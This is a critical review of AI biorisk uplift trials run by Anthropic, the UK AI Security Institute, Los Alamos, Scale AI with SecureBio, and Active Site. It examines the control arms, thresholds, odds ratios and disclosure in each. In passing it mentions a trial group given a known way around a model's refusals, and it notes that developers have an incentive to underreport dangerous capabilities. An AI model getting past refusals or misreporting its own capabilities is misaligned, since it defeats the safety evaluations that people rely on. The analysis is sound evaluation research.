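Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They credit Anthropic with reporting more evaluations than the others, and in more detail, but they also make the most direct published criticism of the company's thresholds.

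Five times the 25% baseline would be 125%, which is possible only if the scale runs past 100%. Anthropic does not give the range. If the maximum is 100%, a model could reach five times the control group's score only if that score was 20% or less. In that case, the test could not have shown "significant additional risk" by this measure, however good the model was, either with the 25% baseline or in February, when the control means were 24% and 27%.

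This probably happened because the fivefold line was meant for a real attacker's chance of success, rather than for written scores. That chance may be tiny without AI, and a tiny chance can easily grow fivefold. Under a rubric with partial credit, someone with a search engine already earns a quarter of the points, so scores can rise at most about fourfold. Anthropic was cautious in one respect when it borrowed the real-world lines, since written scores are easier to raise than real success, but this also put the upper line out of reach.

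Ho and Berg were also puzzled by the alternative version of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. They suggested that Anthropic might be calculating it as

$$\frac{T - C}{T} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

which equals 0.8 exactly when $R = 5$, so that the two versions would be the same threshold. They thought a simple difference, $T - C$, would be a more natural meaning. On that reading the treatment arm would need a score of 105%. The February card suggests another possibility. There Anthropic had preregistered an average score of 80% in the treatment arm as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. If the 0.8 is a leftover from that, it corresponds to a multiplier of 3.2 over a 25% control, which a model could reach.

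The rubric is unpublished, and Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified because details could help an attacker. They doubt that this explains every omission, since publishing the range of possible scores would not help one. They also note that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, and they would trust tests by outside bodies more. They still conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. In their view, the evaluations did not give strong evidence that a chatbot could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon, but made it too plausible to rule out.

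A LessWrong reader raised a different problem in a comment on the post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The reader welcomed the numerical thresholds but asked why they were in the system card and not in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the threshold only in words. This placement lets Anthropic change the numbers between models without amending its policy.

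### Anthropic's case and its laboratory pilot

In September 2025 Anthropic defended its attention to biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It argued that researchers can't tell from a quiz whether a model's knowledge is useful, and that they should compare the model with the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet", though by then a public chatbot was about as easy to open as a search engine.

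A better defence of the internet-only control is that Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, which keeps the baseline fixed. In a later system card, Anthropic describes that year as a time "when AI models were much less capable", which suggests that it counts the chatbots of 2023 as part of the baseline. The control groups had no chatbots, but this probably inflated the multipliers only slightly, because RAND's teams and OpenAI's students gained little from the models of that period.

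Anthropic presented its trials as an update to a 2023 experiment "with a similar research design", which had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. Anthropic explained the different result by saying that models had become much better. That was true, but RAND's 2023 exercise, which fits that description, also differed in design. RAND used teams that included people with relevant experience, gave them up to 80 hours each, and tested models that refused requests. Anthropic's participants had a day or two and a model with no safeguards. Novices with little time have more to gain from such a model, so some of the change may come from the design. The regraded results are better evidence of progress, because the multiplier rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Opus 4 within months, under nearly the same design.

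In Anthropic's trial with 24 novices, one group of eight had a safeguarded model and a known method for getting around its refusals. This group did no better than the internet-only group, despite having an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group with an unrestricted model did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are too small to show that the safeguarded model gave no help, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other ways around the safeguards would work as badly.

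The September article also describes a 2024 wet-lab pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts had suggested. The pilot supports that conclusion only weakly, because it was small and tested basic procedures, while tacit knowledge should matter most in difficult work. Anthropic said the pilot did not provide strong evidence about uplift either way, and it co-funded a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum to find out more.

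### How the control arm shrank

After Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, the safeguards for its most capable models no longer depended on whether they could help novices. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 omits the acquisition trial and instead reports a trial for the next level up, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a challenging virus. The control group again had only internet access, and Anthropic had preregistered an uplift multiplier above 2 as an important signal.

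Opus 4.5's multiplier was 1.97. Its users scored 66.8%, which implies a control mean of about 33.9%. If the control group had scored half a percentage point lower, the multiplier would have been 2.

Anthropic was right not to reuse an old control group in this trial. Participants had four days, compared with two in the corresponding trial for Opus 4, and the control group scored higher with the extra time. The published figures imply that the Opus 4 control group averaged about 27.4%. Measured against that group, Opus 4.5 would have had a multiplier of about 2.4, well above the threshold, but part of the gain would have come from the two extra days.

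Anthropic changed the benchmark for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its protocol trial compared 12 users of that model and 10 users of Claude Opus 4.6 with one internet-only group of six people. The result would now count as notable if the treatment arm averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. The control arm's score does not affect this benchmark, which removes the problem with the multiplier. However, the benchmark also does not measure uplift, since very able participants could meet it without help. Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 failures and, according to Anthropic, wrote significantly better protocols than the control group.

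A second trial in that system card had no control arm. Ten biologists used the model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts judged how much it had helped them.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a chemical trial for Claude Mythos 5 that compared seven people using the model with a control group of three who had only the internet. Anthropic described the uplift as "significant" but gave no scores for either group. With groups of three and seven, a standard rank test reaches significance only if nearly every model user outscores every control participant. The biological scenario trial for the same model had five teams, all with Claude.

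By September 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 listed no controlled uplift trial among its evaluations. Anthropic relied on experts who tried to misuse the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful "beyond textbooks/simple web search". The scale still used an internet-only baseline, but each expert had to imagine it. In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on defending crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Seven of nine participants said that completing the task without the model would have been impossible, but no team attempted it without the model.

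## Trials by the UK AI Security Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory

Two government bodies have run uplift trials in biology: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research. Neither sells AI models, and Ho and Berg would trust this kind of outside testing more than a developer's own. But AISI has published less about its control arms than Anthropic has, and the Los Alamos trial had only ten participants.

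### AISI's baseline

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) defines a human uplift evaluation as a test of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with "existing tools such as internet search". That wording could include chatbots. However, *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024), a paper on AISI's methods, describes the control group as having only the internet. It calls such studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, and says AISI had already run several.

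An internet-only control suits a government better than it suits a company deciding whether to release a model, because a government preparing to defend against attacks also wants to know how much AI as a whole has helped attackers.

AISI did its first cyber work with the security firm Trail of Bits, before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The firm's experts broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that the models of the time might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. AISI acknowledged that this conclusion rested on expert judgement, without a control arm of people working unaided.

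It also reported that models and web search often gave broadly the same level of information. It thought models might add something through coaching and troubleshooting, but that their frequent errors could also leave a novice worse off. It did not describe how it made the comparison.

### Non-experts writing laboratory protocols

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a trial in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for participants who used frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is far above 1, so the models very probably helped.

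It is harder to tell how large the effect was. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds ratio of 4.7 as a risk ratio. AISI gave no success rate for either arm alongside the odds ratio, so readers can't convert it into a risk ratio. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean at four possible control-arm success rates.

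| Control success rate (assumed) | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Participants needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | about 1,770 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | about 390 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | about 150 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | about 160 |

The last column comes from the width of AISI's interval. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

$$\frac{\ln 7.9 - \ln 2.8}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.26$$

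In a simple comparison with $n$ people per arm, each writing one protocol, the square of that standard error equals

$$\frac{1}{n\,p_T(1-p_T)} + \frac{1}{n\,p_C(1-p_C)}$$

and solving for $n$ gives the number of participants.

If only 1% of the control arm had succeeded, AISI would have needed more than 3,500 people to get an interval this narrow, which is implausible. Even with the most favourable success rates, it would have needed about 130 people per arm, more than twice the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Either the trial was unusually large or each participant wrote several protocols. Either way, a fair number of control participants probably succeeded, so the risk ratio was probably well below 5, perhaps 2 or 3.

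### How AISI judged success

AISI scores protocols written by AI models on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that the protocol lacks an essential component and would not work. AISI presumably used the same cut-off for the participants' protocols, though it does not say so. It says it also had some of the AI-generated protocols carried out in a wet lab to check the scores, though Transformer's article gives the impression that this tested what the non-experts had achieved.

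The choice of grader can affect participants' scores. AISI uses AI models to grade the models it tests. In a test about genetically modifying petunias, Pencharz and colleagues had human experts review a small sample of answers that the AI graders had passed as feasible. The experts marked down more than 70% of them, usually because the answer relied on a generic piece of carrier DNA where the rubric required a named one.

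If AISI used AI graders that forgive vague but fluent text, the grading would have favored the treatment arm, because language models are good at producing such text. AISI may well have fixed this problem before the trial, or used human graders who did not know which arm a protocol came from, but a reader can't rule out the bias without knowing the grading method.

Pencharz and colleagues also doubted that written tasks predict success in a laboratory. Scientists have to troubleshoot failed experiments, which writing a plan doesn't require.

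### What AISI left out about the control arm

AISI reports the 4.7 figure without stating how many people took part, how long they had, whether it assigned them at random, or when the trial took place. It also does not name the models or say whether they refused requests. It describes the control arm only as using "the internet alone".

Without the dates and the rules for the control arm, readers can't tell whether its members saw the AI answers that search engines now put above ordinary results. If they did, 4.7 understates the uplift over a web without AI. Without the model versions, readers can't tell whether the figure describes a public product or a helpful-only model, and OpenAI's 2024 study of experts and students with GPT-4 suggested this could matter a great deal. Without the time limit, they can't easily compare the result with Anthropic's planning trials, whose control group scored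 higher when it had more time.

AISI wrote in its 2024 paper that it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. That is a good reason to withhold test questions, which a developer could train a model to answer, and biological details that could help an attacker, but it does not explain omitting the size of the control arm or whether its members could use a chatbot. Anthropic published its control group's average score and approximate size without any obvious harm, though unlike AISI it did not publish a confidence interval.

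### Novices in AISI's laboratory studies

AISI described its laboratory studies in two sentences, reporting that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and did not mention a control arm. Some of the novices might have succeeded with a search engine, as the internet-only group did in Anthropic's small pilot.

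The link between using the model more and succeeding is weak evidence that the model caused the success. Persistent people probably ask more questions and also do better at laboratory work. People who get further into an experiment also have more steps to ask about. Random assignment to a control arm would deal with both problems, but participants chose how much to use the model.

AISI presented these results as a sign that models' troubleshooting skill carries over into real help. The claim is plausible, since the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written troubleshooting questions in AISI's own tests. AISI said it aimed to release more of the laboratory results, but no title on its blog up to late October 2026 suggests that it has done so.

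### The cyber trial AISI commissioned

AISI's cyber results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from models working without a human user. Its evidence about people comes from the randomised hacking trial it commissioned from RAND.

In that trial, Aguirre and colleagues also measured speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and more technical participants did so 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures cover only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the novices who finished with AI were less able on average than those who finished without it, and 2.2 would underestimate the speedup.

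RAND published the number of participants, the trial dates, and the models' names and refusal rates. AISI has published none of these details for its biology protocol trial. Some caution is understandable in biology, but few of these details are sensitive in themselves.

In RAND's follow-up with AI agents, one model that Sperisen and colleagues tested used progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The researchers present this as a finding about attackers, who could exploit systems that someone else has already broken into. It is also a control problem, because at least one agent run did not start from a clean machine. Its time and cost are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the human participants.

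### Los Alamos and OpenAI

OpenAI's partnership with Los Alamos addressed the company's suspicion that laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than information. According to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), Los Alamos researchers began in July 2024 to assess how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive in culture, separating components in a centrifuge and introducing foreign genetic material into an organism.

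The published result is from a pilot on the last of these tasks, with a different model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report that they started with a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. For the trial itself, the team switched to ChatGPT o1, a text model, and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode.

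OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its staff gave technical help. Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research funds. The trial was therefore more independent than one run by a developer, but not entirely separate from OpenAI.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The researchers randomly assigned ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience to two arms of five. One arm had o1 and the internet. The other could use any online material, including papers, suppliers' protocols and blogs, but no AI. Everyone received the same equipment and supplies and had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. Researchers kept the participants apart and watched them, mainly for safety.

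Participants who failed could try again. A machine then analysed the samples for proinsulin, and the team had defined detecting it as success.

| Outcome | Internet only | o1 and internet | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

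The paper's text mostly covers the first two rows. The third comes from its participant-by-participant table and is the row that matches the team's definition of success. On that measure, the two arms differ by one person. With five people per arm, a standard two-sided exact test reaches significance only when one arm has at least four more successes than the other, so almost no realistic effect could have been significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift, but they are about as consistent with no uplift.

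According to the table, two internet-only participants who had failed on day two resumed from day two on their second attempt, while everyone else who tried again started from the beginning. One of the two succeeded. Resuming from day two leaves fewer steps to get wrong, so this may have helped the control arm slightly.

### Expert help in both arms

The control arm had access to expert help, which an internet-only attacker would lack. When participants in either arm got stuck, an expert offered assistance, such as help with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The prompt example applies only to participants with a chatbot. The paper does not describe what help the expert gave participants without one, or report how often each arm needed help.

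This help probably narrowed the gap between the arms, since an expert's hint can replace one from a chatbot. The first attempt is therefore the best measure of what people could do with their assigned tools, although they could get some help then too. The threefold ratio on the first attempt is the figure most favourable to uplift, but it is based on a single success in the control arm.

The team helped participants so that everyone would complete as much of the procedure as possible. This showed where novices fail but prevented a clean comparison with the control arm. The team acknowledged that, because of the help, the control arm's fairly good results should not be taken as a measure of the task's difficulty.

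The paper states that the control arm could use only non-AI resources, but does not explain how the researchers enforced this. The researchers watched participants in the laboratory, but the paper does not report whether anyone checked participants' screens, took their phones or blocked the AI answers in search results. It also does not describe the participants' education or jobs. Employees of a national laboratory may include physicists and engineers, who would probably follow a technical protocol better than most novices, with or without AI.

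### What Los Alamos recommended for later trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy. They argue that very few people in the control group should be able to complete a good task, because a model can't add much if people can already do the task using the internet. Finding a realistic task that is hard enough may be expensive, so they suggest making an ordinary one harder with tight time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

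This advice risks a floor effect if almost every control participant fails the chosen task. And if researchers choose obstacles because they expect a chatbot to help with them, the measured uplift will be larger than on the tasks an attacker would really face. The other suggestion avoids the floor effect by dividing a procedure into parts that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that a single early mistake does not remove someone from the rest of the comparison.

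They also argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed observations of how people use the model. Such observations were useful in this pilot, showing, for example, that participants lost time reading o1's long answers, which a success rate alone would not have revealed. But differences between people are the reason that trials need many participants and random assignment, so they are an argument for larger trials, not against hypothesis testing.

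Their rule of thumb for sample size has a related weakness. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest a treatment group of at least 100 to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is about 63%.

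## The Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices on computer-based biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a study that tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The study used the leading models of 2025. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their odds ratio of 4.16 was similar to the 4.7 that AISI published for its protocol trial. AISI published little about its participants, while Zhang and colleagues reported their control rule, their time limits and many of their scores.

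### Ten people in both arms, 47 in one

Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through 206 written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each participant alternated between tasks with a chatbot (treatment) and tasks without one (control), a within-subjects design. Alternating spreads the benefit of practice about evenly over the two arms, unlike the fixed order in Meta's hacking study. Participants may still have applied what they learned from a chatbot to their control tasks, which would make the uplift look smaller.

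The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. In a between-subjects design, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm and, usually, to a single coding task. Three of the tasks had a five-hour limit, and the fourth, a virology design problem, took up to 13 hours. About 15 people attempted each task.

The study counted participants as novices if they reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments, though one control participant mentioned past wet-lab work in their notes. Some participants had also evaluated language models or written prompts before, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would.

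### The web without its AI answers

Control participants could use ordinary web search and other sources but no language models. They searched in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The researchers logged every model call on the study's own platform but could not see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere, so they could not rule out contamination. They thought it unlikely because most of the people answering the written questions were in-person staff who were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, and so had little reason to cheat.

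They also had little reason to persist with a hard question, whereas a real attacker would presumably try harder. The rules let participants stop once they judged that they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. Low effort probably hurt the control arm more than the treatment arm, because a chatbot gives even a half-hearted participant some answer.

A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

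Treatment participants had the web and several models at once. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and could also use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the study. Once an hour, participants could ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web on its own, for a detailed report. Earlier studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had given each participant a single model. This study measured what the publicly available AI of mid-2025 as a whole added to the web, so its results can't be attributed to any one developer's model.

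### An odds ratio read as a multiplier

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In their abstract they call this "4.16× more accurate", although their results section labels the interval around that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. The two rates show the difference:

$$\frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4, \qquad \frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9$$

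The first figure is the risk ratio and the second is the odds ratio, which falls slightly short of 4.16 only because the published rates are rounded. If the control rate was exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 implies 18% accuracy with AI and a risk ratio of 3.6, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.3. "Three and a half times as accurate" is therefore a fair summary. "Roughly 4x more accurate", which *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study, repeats, is only a modest overstatement because correct answers were rare in both arms.

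Average scores on individual tests are mostly higher than 5% and 17%, probably because those rates are a statistical model's estimates for a typical question and person. The table shows averages for two knowledge tests, one of the coding tasks, and the long virology task.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
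| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The virology and pathogen tests ask about practical laboratory problems. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a person has to pick out the true ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, states that both tests give credit only for an answer that includes every true statement and no false one.

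This rule makes ratios large. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 5.1% would mean judging a single statement correctly about 55% of the time, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$, and a score of 27.7% would mean about 77%. Under these assumptions, the control participants did barely better than chance, which is a floor effect, and a gain from 55% to 77% per statement appears as a ratio above five. The direction of the result does not depend on the rule, because Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, and the treatment arm was ahead on that measure at every checkpoint.

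The ratio for the DNA-fragment task is based on only 15 people. Both the scores and this total are consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding with AI and 1 of 6 succeeding without it. If those are the counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and one more success in the control arm would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 2.3.

If novices using a later model scored 50% on the virology test, its developer could report that they scored nearly 10 times as high as this study's internet-only arm, or 1.8 times as high as a control group that used existing AI and scored the same as this study's treatment arm.

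Scores for control participants, who had only the web, stayed largely flat from one checkpoint to the next on most tests, while treatment scores tended to rise. RAND's internet-only teams may have caught up because they had weeks, but the control novices here showed no sign of catching up within the hours they had. Hourly pay and the freedom to stop may be part of the reason.

### When both arms had the key paper

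AI gave no advantage on the long virology task. The researchers gave both arms the published paper the task is based on. Participants spent the first two hours reading it, then worked through six parts for up to 11 more hours. Those with AI scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.582 for those with only the web.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the paper that participants were given. On other tasks, novices had to find the relevant literature before they could use it, and a model can do much of that work. Here everyone had the paper from the start, so the task tested whether AI helps people interpret it. In support of this explanation, when the researchers ran models alone on the task without supplying the paper, the models consistently found the right literature, which suggests that AI could have helped with that step. One control participant also wrote that a chatbot seemed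 less necessary than on other tasks because there was less information to retrieve.

The researchers report two other faults with this task. One is that they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. That section accounted for 3 of the 10 grading criteria for the sixth part, so they graded people on the other seven. Both arms had the same incomplete instructions, so the omission is unlikely to have removed a gap between them. But it makes the comparison with models working alone unfair, because the researchers graded the models on all ten criteria.

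Refusals are a more serious rival explanation. In the runs without humans, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. Treatment participants used some of the same models and may have met the same refusals, which would have lowered their scores but not the control arm's. However, they had several models and could switch to one that answered.

The study's figure on safeguards does not settle whether they hindered participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of treatment participants had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards, and Scale AI's summary describes these participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers". The figure comes from automated labelling of what participants wrote after their tasks. The questions asked when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but not specifically about refusals, so the 89.6% includes everyone who didn't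 mention the subject. The labelling also found model refusals in the notes of 22% of control participants, who were not allowed to use a model, so it probably picked up a good deal of noise. The 89.6% covers all the tasks, including many that a model would have no reason to refuse.

Chance is a third possible explanation. The study had about 15 participants, so each arm had seven or eight. If we assume that individual scores typically varied by 20 points, the data would fit anything from a loss of about 27 points with AI to a gain of about 18. The results for the separate parts also look noisy. The arms tied on the first part, the treatment arm did significantly better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth, a pattern that handing out a paper would not obviously produce.

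The control arm scored 58% on the long task, far above the 5% and 10% on the knowledge tests. This gap is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation than it looks, because graders marked the long task against a list of criteria, which gave people partial credit, and because the task went to the participants with technical backgrounds.

The paper is still the most plausible explanation for at least part of the missing advantage. A better test would have given the paper to half of each arm to show how much of the uplift depends on finding the source. Without that test, the results suggest that an internet-only control is stronger when its members know what to look for. On a task like this, a 2025 chatbot may help someone who already has the key reference only a little, but may help someone who starts without it a lot. Meta's planning study had the reverse arrangement, in which the teams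 with Llama 3 had a library of papers and the control teams had none.

### Comparing novices with experts

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests and report that novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0% for the experts, and 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

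These experts were not an arm of the trial. Much like the novices in the control arm, they could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the same three expert scores, rounded, to judge a coding model, so the scores appear to be SecureBio's standard baselines for its tests. According to Meta, the molecular biology figure is the median score of experts who each answered questions in their own field.

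The novices and experts therefore worked under different conditions. The novices benefited from extra time, while the experts benefited from answering only questions in their own field. If the other expert scores are also medians, they are being compared with the novices' means, which a few high scorers can pull upwards.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose important differences between the test they give an AI model and the one they give its human comparison group. The same standard would be useful when both groups are human. Zhang and colleagues publish both time limits, but they give the experts' limit in the methods section and the novices' in an appendix. They also had the data for a closer match, because participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes. Comparing the first guesses with the experts' answers would have removed most of the difference in time.

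On the three coding tasks, novices can be compared with experts who had the same five hours. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave these tasks to biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They told the biologists not to use AI, and checked by taking screenshots and comparing the submissions with model-written answers. On the DNA-fragment task, 12 experts averaged 33%, compared with 78% for novices with AI. On a task about screening DNA orders, 13 experts averaged 22%, while no novice in either arm scored above zero. Liu and colleagues corrected simple programming errors before scoring, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable, but the gap on the fragment task is too wide for that to explain much of it.

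Novices with AI outperformed unaided experts on some of these tasks, including one where both groups had the same amount of time. What the novices contributed is less clear. On the pathogen test, the models working alone averaged 41.1%, almost exactly the score of the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly double the novices' 25.3%. By November 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, 13 open-weight models had scored between 43% and 59% on that test without human help.

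Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But participants had found this benchmark's questions online, and looking up answers to a few of the 18 questions could account for the lead.

Scale AI opens its summary by claiming that "years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours" with a language model. That holds for scores on some of these tests, but the study did not check whether the novices could answer questions afterward without the models. No experts worked with the models, so the study can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or raises both groups' scores.

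## The Active Site laboratory trial

The Los Alamos study had five people per arm, too few to show whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders, so this is probably the larger study that Anthropic had said it was co-funding. The Forum and a second funder each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

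From 26 June to 22 August, participants worked in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet-only control arm and 77 to an arm with the internet and AI. The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and the primary outcome was the share of participants who completed all three. The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site chose materials that were incompatible from one task to the next.

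Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out the equipment and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help, whereas at Los Alamos an expert stepped in when participants got stuck.

Active Site registered the design before the trial began and the detailed statistical plan later, while the analysts still did not know who was in which arm. The people assessing the samples did not know either, because two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from different arms together.

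Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, cloning or the RNA method. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. An internet-only arm of such people should perform better than one drawn from the general population.

The treatment arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and switch between them. Active Site added new models as they came out, so GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

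### What the control arm could use

Hong and colleagues published a list of the resources the control arm could use, with a reason for each rule. The table condenses this list and adds the rule on AI, which they describe separately.

| Resource | Control arm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites, such as Wikipedia, YouTube and suppliers' pages | Allowed | Novices could use them in real life |
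| Search engines, including image search | Allowed | Same, and image search can identify unfamiliar supplies |
| Research databases, preprints, online courses and textbooks | Allowed | Same |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums and social media | Read only | Posting could bring in outside help |
| Chatrooms, messaging apps and email | Blocked | They allow live outside help |
| AI tools, including AI summaries in search results | Blocked | AI is the treatment under test |

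Firewalls on the study's devices and network enforced the ban on AI. The treatment arm had the same web access and the same limits on contacting people as the control arm, plus the permitted models. Neither arm was supposed to study the tasks outside the sessions.

The trial's limits on contacting people probably weakened the control arm more than the treatment arm, which would inflate the measured uplift. A beginner at home whose cells keep dying can post a photograph on a forum and ask what went wrong, but in the trial only the treatment arm could ask its own questions and get replies. If so, the trial's finding that the effect was small is a little more convincing.

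All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment. It covered writing prompts, working with images and documents, and dealing with invented answers, and used no examples from the study's tasks. Because both arms took the course, it cannot explain a difference between them. The course also meant that people in the control arm had just learned to use chatbots and then had to do without them for eight weeks, both at home and in the laboratory. Four of them reported using chatbots occasionally.

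### What the two arms achieved

The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests. All 153 people count, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
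| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Five people in the control arm completed the core sequence, compared with four in the treatment arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change a result like that.

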